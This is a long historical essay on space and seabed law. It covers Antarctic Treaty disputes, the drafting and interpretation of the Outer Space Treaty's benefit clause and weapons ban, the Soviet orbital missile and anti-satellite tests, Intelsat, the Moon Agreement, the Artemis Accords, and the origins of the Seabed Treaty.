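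The meetings have become less productive. At Hiroshima in May 2026, an overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species because the sea ice it breeds on is shrinking. Opposition from China and Russia was enough to block the proposal, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026). The meeting did create two new protected areas on land and urged governments to report their activities properly.

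It also turned down all three countries that had asked for the right to vote: Canada, Belarus and Türkiye. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records that the parties examined each candidate "on its own merit" and found no consensus on any. The treaty's test for applicants is research, but a government can oppose an applicant without proving that its research is inadequate. Belarus is a close ally of Russia and Canada a firm supporter of Ukraine, so each probably has opponents among the 29 voting parties regardless of its research.

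Outsiders have had trouble following these disputes because the parties negotiate behind closed doors. After a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea, the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out in less than a month. In *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026), Walters describes this as possibly the fastest publication yet.

The consensus rule lets two governments block protection for a penguin, but it also lets any one government keep the mining ban in place, so countries that resent the blocking still have good reason to keep the rule. The separate commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean also works by consensus. In November 2026 it failed to agree on a protected area off the western Antarctic Peninsula. According to Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, this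 was the tenth year in a row without a new protected area.

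## How the Outer Space Treaty came to promise benefit to all countries, 1957 to 1967

In September 1960, less than ten months after the Antarctic Treaty was signed, President Eisenhower used it as a precedent for outer space, although the Pentagon had accepted the treaty on condition that it not become one. He asked the UN General Assembly to agree that no country could claim the Moon or the planets, that nobody would fight there, and that nobody would put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. He wanted to act quickly because governments had not yet acquired interests in space that they would want to protect, and he warned that before many years "the point of no return may have passed" (Galloway 1997, *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*).

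Those proposals became the firmest rules of the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty's promise that space would benefit all countries came instead from a phrase that both superpowers used freely but had not defined.

### From resolutions to drafts

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, lawyers were already arguing about how soon to write rules for space. Chester Ward, the US Navy's chief lawyer, compared the task to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Others replied that governments had waited too long to regulate the atomic bomb and had lost control of it. In 1961 William Hyman, a New York lawyer, wrote a "Magna Carta of Space" that would have made space the common property of all people and given them the benefits of its resources. Hyman's terms were too absolute for other space lawyers to take seriously, according to *The Province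 of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of the treaty.

The General Assembly went more slowly. In December 1961 it adopted Resolution 1721, based on an American draft, which commended two principles to governments. International law applies in space, and space is free for all states to use but not open to national claims. Two years later the Assembly unanimously adopted a fuller declaration of legal principles. The wording on benefit, as Galloway and Töpfer quote it, developed as follows:

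| Year | Text | Wording on benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Law that created NASA | "for the benefit of all mankind" | American law |
| 1961 | Resolution 1721 | satellite communication "should be available to the nations of the world" | Recommendation |
| 1962 | Soviet draft declaration | "for the benefit and in the interests of the whole of mankind" | Proposal |
| 1963 | UN declaration of principles | "for the benefit and in the interests of all mankind" | Recommendation |
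| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty, Article I | "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" | Treaty obligation |

American officials later traced the promise to their own law of 1958, but the Soviet draft of 1962 is much closer to the final words. "Who can oppose this key provision," a Soviet delegate asked at the time. Nobody opposed it, which suggests that nobody expected it to require much of them. The change from "all mankind" to "all countries" gave the promise beneficiaries that could complain for themselves at the United Nations, where governments have delegates and mankind as a whole does not.

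Resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. Dembling and Arons (1967), two lawyers at NASA, treated the 1963 declaration in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* as evidence of customary law, but without a treaty's binding force. A treaty soon began to look urgent. An early Soviet probe carrying the Soviet flag had struck the Moon, and Moscow had claimed nothing. But in February 1966 another probe landed gently and sent back photographs, and people were likely to follow. A State Department paper warned that claims to the Moon "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth".

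President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, and the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, later recalled that the two governments already agreed on 80 percent of the treaty when talks opened in Geneva in July. Both had copied freely from the Antarctic Treaty and the earlier resolutions, sometimes word for word.

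### Moon bases and tracking stations

Two disputes nearly stopped the negotiation. The United States wanted "full access at all times" to any installation on the Moon, much like the right inspectors already had in Antarctica. The Soviet Union proposed visits "on a basis of reciprocity" that would need the host's permission, and argued that unannounced visitors could endanger a base and its crew. American negotiators suspected a trick, because if Soviet officials never asked to see an American base, Moscow could say that Americans had no right to see a Soviet one.

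The other dispute concerned tracking stations, which follow spacecraft from the ground. A spacecraft in orbit spends much of its time out of sight of its own country, so a space programme needs stations abroad. The United States had negotiated for them with Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, among others. Andrei Gromyko, who had rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 and was now the Soviet foreign minister, feared that America's friends would shut his country out. His delegation demanded that any party giving one country access to tracking stations give all parties equal access.

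This would have been a real duty to share, but it would have fallen mainly on countries with land to offer and no rockets. Those countries objected loudly. On 22 September Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, told Soviet diplomats that their two governments might be the only ones to sign a treaty on those terms.

The Soviets also noticed that their rule would let the United States ask for a station on Soviet soil. They dropped the demand, and in exchange the Americans accepted the Soviet formula on inspection. In the treaty text on the NTI website, Article XII opens stations and vehicles on the Moon to other parties "on a basis of reciprocity" after "reasonable advance notice". Article X requires governments only to "consider on a basis of equality" any request to observe the flight of a spacecraft, and leaves the terms to the countries concerned.

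Each side gave up a demand, but neither had to change what it was already doing. The United States kept its tracking stations, and the Soviet Union kept foreigners' stations off its territory. No country had a Moon base to inspect. The lunar inspection rule was weaker than the one the Soviet Union had already accepted in Antarctica, where it had stations running and agreed to inspection without notice.

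### What countries without rockets asked for

Between 1958 and 1967 the United Nations grew from 82 members to 123, mostly as former colonies became independent. Some of the new members provided land for Western launching or tracking sites. American and Soviet officials expected such countries to want more than permission to go to space. Buono finds that the officials put references to the benefit of all into their drafts mainly to "head off the snow-balling of support for unsound or disadvantageous international measures".

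Brazil wanted the promise in the numbered articles, where it would create an obligation. According to Buono, the Brazilian delegation had the passage on benefit moved from the preamble of the Soviet draft to Article I. The minutes that Töpfer cites suggest a smaller change. On 20 July 1966 the British delegate said he had difficulty understanding "the province of all mankind" in the first sentence of the Soviet Article I, so some version of that sentence was already there. India doubted that the sentence created a legal obligation, and Italy and France also discussed putting it in the preamble. The Soviet delegate replied that it had been in the body of the 1963 declaration, and the sentence stayed in Article I.

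Goldberg later told the Senate that Brazil had proposed the words "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development". The accounts are consistent if the Soviet Union supplied the promise and Brazil had those words added to it. A version of the words also remains in the preamble. Brazil's addition prevents a space power from excluding a country from the promise because it is poor or has few scientists, but it does not define what that country should receive.

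The United Arab Republic proposed a paragraph under which the space powers would "undertake to accord facilities and to provide possibilities to the non-space powers", but the other delegations did not adopt it. The republic also sought a ban on "hostile propaganda" from broadcasting satellites. The final treaty has no article on this, only a line in the preamble that applies a 1947 UN resolution against warlike propaganda to space. *Back in the Day* (2023), a post on the blog Ground Based Space Matters, describes how Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, invoked the First Amendment when he told senators about a request to control propaganda.

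Liberia's president, William Tubman, wanted to stop the space race rather than share in it. He called for an international moratorium of up to ten years, which he hoped African states would negotiate. He argued that people had often acquired knowledge faster than they learned to use it, citing the cotton gin, which he linked to slavery, and quantum mechanics, which had led to the atomic bomb. He also argued that countries without rockets deserved a say because they would suffer from the mistakes of those that had them. "We share the same heavens with the greatest Powers," he said. No moratorium followed. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty declares space free for exploration by all states, and two Americans walked on the Moon in 1969.

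Brazil's phrase is the developing countries' clearest gain, though it did not commit the space powers to any particular act. Buono also credits the developing countries with the ban on national claims and the rule that states must follow the UN Charter in space. But both rules were already in the 1961 resolution, which the United States had drafted, and the superpowers had their own reasons to want them.

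### How the Senate read Article I

The American representative at the United Nations called the first paragraph of Article I a "strong safeguard" for states with no space programme (Hobe 2007, *Outer Space as the Province of Mankind*), but American officials described the paragraph differently at home.

The United States could not ratify the treaty without the Senate's consent, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee opened hearings on 7 March 1967. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee asked, "To just what are we binding ourselves by this Article I, paragraph 1?" He wanted to know whether Comsat, the satellite company set up under a 1962 law, would have to serve every nation. J. William Fulbright, the committee's chairman, thought the clause gave the impression that developing countries expected to use Comsat "free of charge, so to speak". The State Department had wanted a quick negotiation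 partly to keep communications satellites out of the talks, but the senators raised the subject at the hearings.

Goldberg answered that the clause repeated a policy Congress had declared in 1958. He said it created no legal obligations about the terms of cooperation on any present or future space project. When the United States wanted to share satellites, it made a specific agreement, as it had with the members of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The 1962 law had already called for attention to the needs of poorer countries, but it treated them as customers and mentioned charges for the service.

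Senator Frank Lausche asked why the treaty used the odd word "province". Goldberg said that it came from the 1963 declaration and meant the same as "benefit". Galloway, who later studied space treaties for the Senate, points out that the word does not appear in that declaration. Senator Clifford Case was not convinced by Goldberg's definition. He took "province" to mean that anybody could go into space, which is different from receiving benefits from it. Case's distinction has lasted better than Goldberg's answer, and much of the later legal dispute is about that distinction.

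The committee did not want to amend the treaty, so it recorded in its April 1967 report its understanding that nothing in the paragraph changed the right of the United States "to determine how it shares the benefits and results of its space activities". On 25 April the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none. Senators had worried far more about Soviet cheating and weapons in orbit than about benefits, and Buono thinks none of them wanted to be seen voting against a ban on nuclear weapons in space.

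An understanding in a committee report does not alter a treaty for its other parties, but it is good evidence of what the United States thought it was accepting. The Senate agreed to a promise of benefit on the assumption that the United States alone would decide what to share. A promise on those terms is almost impossible to break, and it did not require the United States to share anything.

### What Article I obliges anyone to do

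Lawyers still read the clause in three ways. Some think it creates a binding duty to share. Others think it requires countries to have regard for others and not shut them out. The most sceptical think it is a statement of purpose that binds nobody until governments agree on something more specific, which was roughly Goldberg's position.

In 1967 only two countries could reach space, so equal permission to go there would have been worth little to the rest. Hobe, a space lawyer at the University of Cologne, therefore argues that the clause is meant to secure equality in fact as well as in law. On this reading, space powers should let other countries take part in using space and its resources, and help those that cannot yet do so alone. Hobe does not say that the clause forbids profit.

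The wording supports some kind of obligation. Article I uses "shall", it comes first among the operative articles, and its beneficiaries are all countries, including those that never joined the treaty. But it does not specify what must be shared, in what proportion, or who decides. The phrase "province of all mankind", which describes activities and not places, does not settle these questions. Töpfer compares the treaty's other official language versions, which are equally authoritative. The French word means a prerogative, and the Russian word means a possession or wealth. Töpfer concludes that the phrase points to a shared entitlement to space activities or a shared responsibility for them, though the Russian word on its own could suggest something closer to common property. The British delegate asked in 1966 what the phrase meant legally, and the surviving minutes contain no answer.

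The drafting record is evidence against reading Article I as a duty to share. If the article had obliged the space powers to provide facilities, the United Arab Republic would have had little reason to propose a separate paragraph saying so. But the record also makes it hard to read the clause as only a statement of purpose, since delegates considered moving it to the preamble on that ground and decided to keep it in Article I.

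Töpfer prefers to read Article I as a duty of regard, which fits both the wording and the record. But it is hard to tell when a state has broken such a duty. Töpfer concedes that the treaty does not settle whether to judge each launch separately or a country's space policy as a whole. Article IX already requires "due regard" for the interests of other parties, so on this reading Article I mainly extends that regard to countries outside the treaty and adds a general duty to cooperate.

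### The 1996 declaration

In 1988 the UN's space committee put the clause's application on its agenda, giving developing countries a chance to strengthen it. The Secretary-General asked governments how they understood the clause, and thirty replied. Chile asserted a right to share in the benefits of space and argued that the right existed even without a mechanism for sharing them. Bulgaria stressed voluntary cooperation, Germany pointed to bilateral agreements, and the Soviet Union emphasised the sovereign equality of states. Most of the governments that wanted firmer rules had no space programme, while those with established programmes preferred to choose their own partners.

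In 1991 a group of developing countries, again including Brazil, proposed principles that would have created broad obligations to transfer technology. The committee was deadlocked for three years. Germany and France then offered a text that praised cooperation but did not require it, and in December 1996 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a compromise.

The declaration repeats the promise of Article I and adds that states should take particular account of the needs of developing countries. It encourages states to exchange expertise and help others build their own space capabilities. But its second paragraph leaves them "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in joint work, as long as the terms are fair and acceptable to both sides. Galloway notes that the U.S. Senate committee had written down the same interpretation in 1967, almost thirty years before every country was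 willing to accept it.

The declaration's legal status determines how much this settles. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers interpreting a treaty take into account any later agreement between the parties about its meaning. Töpfer treats the declaration as such an agreement because its title repeats the language of Article I and its preamble refers to applying the principle. Rossana Deplano, a legal scholar whom Töpfer cites, sees no sign in the negotiations that governments meant to settle on one interpretation. Even if Deplano is right, it is hard to argue that states accepted a duty to share in 1967 when they refused to write one down in 1996. Hobe accepts that the declaration narrowed the clause, and that specific obligations now need further cooperation from developed countries "based upon their free will".

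The duty of regard is therefore the best-supported reading, although in practice it is close to a statement of purpose. A government would probably break Article I by trying to keep other countries out of space, but not by keeping its data and profits to itself.

Governments have carried out the promise mostly by teaching. After a UN conference in 1968 on the practical uses of space, a delegate from Sierra Leone suggested appointing somebody to promote these uses full time. The suggestion led to the UN Programme on Space Applications in 1971, which began with courses and fellowships in subjects such as weather forecasting and the use of satellite images. Later programmes have helped countries develop satellites and write space laws. These programmes give countries without rockets some of the "possibilities" that the United Arab Republic had asked for, but the space powers choose how much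 to contribute.

The argument has recently revived. In 2023 Russia told a UN working group on space resources that Article I entitles all countries to benefit, not only those that have invested. The United States quoted the same clause in its submission but did not draw that conclusion. In 2026 the African Group at the United Nations began collecting governments' views on how to apply Article I and the 1996 declaration, ahead of a UN space conference planned for 2027. Brazil and Germany, which were on opposite sides in the 1990s, both sponsor the wider initiative. Its stated aim is to find "practical and consensual avenues for cooperation", so the space powers can still refuse.

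## Weapons, satellites and mining in space since 1967

The Outer Space Treaty let each government decide how much of its space programme to share. Its rules on weapons, in Article IV, are much more exact, so they are more likely to contain a concession by the space powers.

### What Article IV bans

Article IV sets one rule for all of space and a stricter one for the Moon and other celestial bodies. Parties may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth, or "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner". On celestial bodies, they also may not build military bases, test weapons of any kind or hold military manoeuvres. As in Antarctica, soldiers may still take part in scientific work.

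This leaves armed forces considerable freedom. A missile may carry a nuclear warhead through space on the way to its target, because the warhead is not stationed there. A government may put guns, lasers or ordinary explosives into orbit, build weapons that shoot down satellites, and use its own satellites to spy on an enemy or guide bombs. The duty to act "exclusively for peaceful purposes" covers the celestial bodies but not the space between them. In January 1975 the Soviet Union fired a cannon from a space station, Salyut 3, without breaking Article IV.

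The treaty also gives nobody a right to inspect a satellite. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*, American negotiators were under orders to abandon the talks if the treaty had to include access to satellites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1966 that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. Officials answered that a single hidden bomb would not change the military balance, and that a force large enough to matter would be very hard to hide.

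### The Soviet orbital missile

On 25 January 1967, two days before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to attack from orbit. American officials called it a fractional orbital bombardment system because its warhead would come down before completing an orbit.

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls towards its target in an arc. The US Secretary of Defense described the new one to reporters in the Pentagon's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967). An attack would go roughly like this:

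1. A large missile puts the warhead into an orbit only about 100 miles up, where radar on the ground sees it much later.
2. The warhead can take the long way round, over the southern polar region, and approach the United States from the side where it had no warning radars.
3. About 500 miles and three minutes from the target, a rocket fires to slow the warhead, which drops out of orbit.

The system achieved surprise by sacrificing payload and accuracy. Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, an intelligence note to the Secretary of State, counted eleven tests by early August and estimated that a warhead would typically miss by up to three nautical miles. That was accurate enough to hit an airfield but not a missile in a concrete silo, so the system's most likely use was to destroy American bombers before they took off. Some officials were not sure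 that it was a weapon. In October a memo to Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the president's space council, suggested that the Soviet Union was most likely practising how to bring cosmonauts home from the Moon.

McNamara announced the tests on 3 November, less than a month after the treaty took effect. When reporters asked whether the tests violated it, he replied that the Soviet Union had agreed not to place warheads "in full orbit" and that this was only a partial one. Article IV contains no mention of full orbits. Welsh objected the next day that a spacecraft is in orbit once it has the height and speed to go all the way round. He was right about the physics, because a warhead travelling at that speed, about 7.8 kilometres a second at 100 miles up, would keep circling if its braking rocket failed.

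Spurgeon Keeny, an arms control adviser at the White House, reached McNamara's conclusion with a better argument. Article IV bans objects "carrying nuclear weapons", but not developing or testing the missile, and nobody had evidence that the test vehicles carried any nuclear weapons. Keeny also thought the article was meant to stop governments from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, so it did not cover a weapon that they would launch only in war. He advised saying little about partial orbits, because the Soviet missile could clearly complete several full ones.

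The State Department went further on 10 November, telling American embassies that even a test with a live warhead would have been legal because the warhead would not complete an orbit. It added that the treaty would not prevent the United States from building such a weapon if it decided it needed one.

The Space Review attributes this lenient reading mainly to the Johnson administration's need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The missing warhead was reason enough not to accuse Moscow, so the statement about live warheads was unnecessary, and it narrowed the ban for later cases. When President Putin showed an animation in 2018 of a new missile taking the southern route, the State Department accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles rather than the Outer Space Treaty.

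The Soviet Union put its first orbital missiles on alert in August 1969 and built 18 silos for them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' web profile *R-36O / SL-X-?*. It retired them in 1983. The SALT II agreement of 1979 had required it to destroy twelve of the silos and convert the rest, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005). The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments mostly kept to it. By then Soviet submarines could strike with just as little warning, so Moscow hardly needed the orbital missiles.

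### Weapons against satellites

Both superpowers began work on anti-satellite weapons before the treaty and continued afterwards. The American Program 437 used a missile, based on a Pacific island, with a 1.4-megaton warhead that would probably have destroyed any satellite within eight kilometres, according to the Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The warhead stayed on the ground until needed, so Article IV did not apply to it. The Soviet system put an interceptor into orbit, where it caught up with its target and exploded.

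| Weapon | Years of tests | Number of tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Bold Orion | 1959 | 1 | Passed within 6.4 km of a satellite |
| US, Program 437 | 1964–1970 | about 10 | Near passes, without a live warhead |
| Soviet orbital interceptor | 1968–1982 | about 20 | Destroyed several targets |
| US, missile fired from an F-15 | 1984–1986 | 5 | Destroyed a satellite in September 1985 |
| China, SC-19 | 2005–2007 | 3 | Destroyed a weather satellite in January 2007 |
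| US, naval interceptor | 2008 | 1 | Destroyed a failed spy satellite |
| India | 2019 | 2 | Destroyed a satellite at the second attempt |
| Russia, Nudol | 2014–2021 | about 10 | Destroyed an old satellite in November 2021 |

The Soviet Union paused its anti-satellite tests in the early 1970s but then resumed them. In June 1978 President Carter opened talks with the Soviets on a ban, but the talks failed after three rounds. The United States was behind and did not want to lock in the Soviet lead. A ban would also have required inspecting dozens of other programmes, because almost any long-range missile could be used against a satellite.

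Debris has done more than law to discourage these tests. China's 2007 test created 3,536 pieces large enough to track, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The pieces threaten every country's satellites, including those of the country that carried out the test. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests with missiles of this kind. Several dozen countries have since made the same pledge, but China, India and Russia have not. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) finds that 13 countries are developing ways to interfere with satellites, but that they have used only non-destructive methods, such as jamming, in war.

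### Whether the treaty cost anyone anything

The treaty also did not slow the race to the Moon, though it had declared the Moon open to everyone. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, so for some years only the United States could have landed people on the Moon and claimed it. In November 1969 Congress passed a law requiring astronauts on American missions to plant only the American flag and stating that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty. The United States kept to the treaty's ban on claims, but this was no sacrifice because it had proposed the ban itself.

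The historian Walter McDougall, writing in the 1980s, called the Outer Space Treaty "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping weapons out of space. He mocked diplomats for celebrating as if they had prevented a colonial war between astronauts with ray guns. The political scientist Everett Dolman is harsher, seeing the treaty as a manoeuvre that bought the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. The historian Hal Brands, by contrast, argues that it helped create the atmosphere in which governments could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missile treaties of the 1970s. Buono, who sets out these views in *The Province of All Mankind*, rejects both the dismissive and the celebratory ones. He argues that the treaty was a real compromise between the superpowers and newly independent countries, and the product of ten years of legal work, but that it did little to slow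 the arming of space with conventional weapons.

McDougall's view fits the evidence on weapons best. More than three years before the treaty, the United States had cancelled a spaceplane that might have carried nuclear bombs. McNamara said his department had also studied an orbital missile some years earlier and found no need for it. The Pentagon did cut military spending on space after 1967, from $6 billion in 1969 to $3.8 billion in 1975, and it dropped a planned military space station. But the Vietnam War was expensive, and machines could do much of the work planned for the station's crew.

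Part of the American military, however, did want a weapon that Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbade. In June 1967 *The New York Times* reported that the Pentagon planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors into orbit to destroy incoming missiles. The Joint Chiefs had tried in 1963 to keep the UN resolution on which Article IV draws from ruling out such a system, but the State Department's lawyers now concluded that it would break the treaty. It is doubtful that the United States could have built the system, and nobody has shown that the country would have paid for it.

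Brands's argument is harder to test because it concerns mood. The dispute over the Soviet missile does show a link between the treaties, but a slightly embarrassing one, because officials protected the Non-Proliferation Treaty by interpreting the Outer Space Treaty loosely.

Another agreement, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, did more to limit weapons in orbit. It banned the testing and deployment of space-based missile defences. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, was hard to reconcile with that ban, as its plans came to include thousands of small interceptors orbiting the Earth. The Soviet Union responded with a laser platform called Skif. *The Province of All Mankind* describes how a model of it reached space in 1987, suffered a software fault and fell into the Pacific. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and nothing has replaced its ban.

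### Nuclear weapons and interceptors since 2024

Article IV may now require Russia to give up a military advantage that it did not have to give up in 1967. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, though President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. One nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable satellites over a huge area, as the United States discovered by accident in a 1962 test. The United States and its companies now have thousands of satellites in low orbit, and Ukraine's army depends on some of them. Russia could not realistically shoot down so many one at a time, so it has a motive for putting a nuclear weapon in orbit that neither superpower had when they signed the treaty.

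On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm Article IV and to call on governments not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia argued that the council should call for a ban on all weapons in space, but an amendment to add that call had failed. Russia remained bound by the treaty, but its veto blocked the call not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit, which went beyond Article IV. As Keeny had pointed out in 1967, the article does not stop a government from developing such a weapon.

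In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit, and the Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototypes that November. The interceptors would carry no nuclear weapons, so Article IV allows them. But an interceptor that can hit a missile can probably hit a satellite too, and the Secure World Foundation says in a fact sheet that deploying them could deepen concern about American weapons in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Thinking About Anti-Satellite Warfare* (2026) argues that Golden Dome gives Russian planners a growing incentive to bypass treaty norms and use a nuclear weapon against satellites in low orbit. That doesn't mean Russia has decided to do so, and such an explosion would wreck Russian and Chinese satellites as well. There is no public evidence that anyone has put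 a nuclear weapon into orbit.

### Intelsat

Countries without rockets received benefits from space, often as gifts. The United States has let other countries pick up pictures from its weather satellites since the 1960s, and it lets anyone use GPS. But a government that gives a service away can also limit it, and until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one.

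Members of Intelsat, by contrast, had rights as joint owners of its satellites. The United States and a group of mostly Western governments founded Intelsat in August 1964 to run a single worldwide system of communications satellites. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty did not yet exist, so it cannot have been the reason for these rights, although Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1971 cites it. Each member held its share through a telephone authority or company, which for the United States was Comsat, and each country paid for its own ground stations.

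The permanent agreement tied each country's investment, return and votes to its share of the traffic. A country with 2 percent of the traffic supplied about 2 percent of the capital, received 2 percent of the return and had 2 percent of the votes on the Board of Governors. Its share and votes grew as its traffic grew. The smallest share was 0.05 percent, and small members could combine their shares to win a seat.

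The United States dominated Intelsat at first. The founders set shares by expected traffic, which gave America's Comsat 61 percent, Western Europe 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan 8.5 percent between them. Every share would shrink as more countries joined, but Comsat's could not fall below 50.6 percent. Comsat also managed the system. It could block any decision, but major ones needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote, or 73.5 percent when Comsat held 61. To pass them, Comsat had to persuade some of the Europeans or several smaller members.

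The other members would not accept a permanent American majority. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no country could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and by the 1980s the American share was down to about a quarter. The United States had wanted control, had it and gave much of it up, so Intelsat meets the test for restraint better than any weapon in Article IV does. It gave up control mainly because a telephone call needs equipment at both ends and Europe could have built a rival system, and less because of the promise to benefit all countries. Washington still protected its position. It offered to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only if its owners did not use it to compete with Intelsat, and this condition helped convince Europeans that they needed their own rocket.

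Poorer countries gained most from Intelsat's pricing rule, which required it to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. Busy routes across the Atlantic therefore helped to pay for quiet ones in Africa and Asia. Before satellites, a call between two African countries often went through London or Paris. Countries outside Intelsat could use the system too. An early ground station cost several million dollars, but membership eventually passed 140. The Soviet Union, which had set up a rival called Intersputnik in 1971, joined in 1991.

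Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors entered the market and the US Congress pressed for the change. A small intergovernmental body remained to oversee service to countries that depended on Intelsat. SES, a Luxembourg company, bought the business in July 2025. Some people now suggest Intelsat as a model for an international AI project because, for more than thirty years before it was privatized, it gave poorer countries a service at a known price and a small vote on how to run it.

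### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979, promised much more than Intelsat had but created no organisation to deliver it. It declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No country, company or person may own resources while they are still in the ground. When mining is "about to become feasible", the parties are to set up an international regime that shares the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

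The agreement allows scientists to take samples and missions to use lunar materials to support themselves. It does not specify who would issue mining licences, what share of the proceeds others would get or how countries would vote. Investors could not know the terms until someone had found a way to mine profitably. American enthusiasts for space settlement lobbied the Senate against the agreement, and the United States was already having doubts about the same formula for the seabed. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed.

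The Moon Agreement took effect in 1984 after only five ratifications. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, leaving 17 parties. None of the 17 has launched a person into space on its own rocket. India and France signed the agreement but did not ratify it.

### Mining laws and the Artemis Accords

With no international regime for space mining in place, the United States passed its own law, which President Obama signed in November 2015. It entitles American citizens "to possess, own, transport, use, and sell" any resource they obtain from an asteroid or elsewhere in space. It also states that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

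Supporters of these laws say that a mining company may keep its ore just as a fishing boat keeps its catch. Past practice partly supports this view. The United States and the Soviet Union treated the Moon rocks they brought home as their own, other governments did not object, and in 1993 an auction house sold a few grains from a Soviet mission for $442,500. Critics reply that a few hundred kilograms of scientific samples are a poor precedent for an industry. They also note that Article II bans appropriation "by any other means", and argue that a company with the sole right to take all the ice from a crater has most of what an owner would have.

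In April 2020 President Trump signed an order on the recovery of space resources. It says the United States does not view outer space "as a global commons", and it instructs the State Department to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. That October the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon. The accords say that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also provide for temporary "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should coordinate before approaching. The useful ice on the Moon seems to lie mainly in dark craters near the poles, so whoever arrives first could use a zone to keep the best sites for a long time.

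The Artemis Accords are political commitments, not a treaty. Signatories intend to publish their scientific data and help one another's astronauts in an emergency, but the accords do not require them to share mining proceeds. Governments have accepted these terms much more readily than those of the Moon Agreement. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Several parties to the Moon Agreement, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, have also signed the accords. China and Russia have joined neither and plan to build their own lunar research station.

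## The seabed as common heritage, 1967 to 1994

The Moon Agreement took the phrase "common heritage of mankind" from a debate about the seabed. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, opened that debate with a speech on 1 November 1967, three weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect. Malta had been independent for only three years, and an American congressman had asked whether Britain was behind the idea. Pardo said Malta had taken no other country's advice.

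He warned that the major powers might put weapons on the deep seabed, and that countries with the right technology might seize its metals. Malta's written proposal to the United Nations called for a treaty reserving the deep seabed for peaceful purposes forever. An international agency would hold the seabed as trustee for all countries, and the net proceeds would be used mainly to help poor countries develop. Governments agreed on a weapons treaty within four years, but they took until 1994 to settle the terms for mining.

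### Weapons on the seabed

According to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Pardo's main military concern was the nuclear submarine. Submarines were almost impossible to detect, so a country that had them could strike back even after a devastating attack. Listening devices on the seabed could take away that assurance. Armed forces might also base anti-missile defences on undersea mountains, or keep nuclear missiles moving near the bottom. To protect these installations from spies, they would probably close the water above to foreign ships. Pardo also cited a two-week-old magazine report that some people were considering sinking nuclear missiles in capsules off enemy coasts and firing them by remote control.

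In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on all military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from shore, according to the FAS history. The United States would accept a ban only on weapons of mass destruction. Its navy already had lines of microphones on the seabed to track Soviet submarines, and the Soviet draft would have outlawed those microphones.

The Seabed Arms Control Treaty, which opened for signature in February 1971, followed the American approach. Its preamble, in NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971), recognises "the common interest of mankind" in using the seabed peacefully. More than 12 miles from the coast, parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed, or build launchers or storage sites for them there. Parties may observe one another's activities but have no right to enter an installation.

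The treaty leaves out submarines, which carried most of the nuclear weapons in the sea. American officials said a submarine would not break the treaty even if it rested on the bottom. The treaty also allows microphones, ordinary mines and other conventional weapons.

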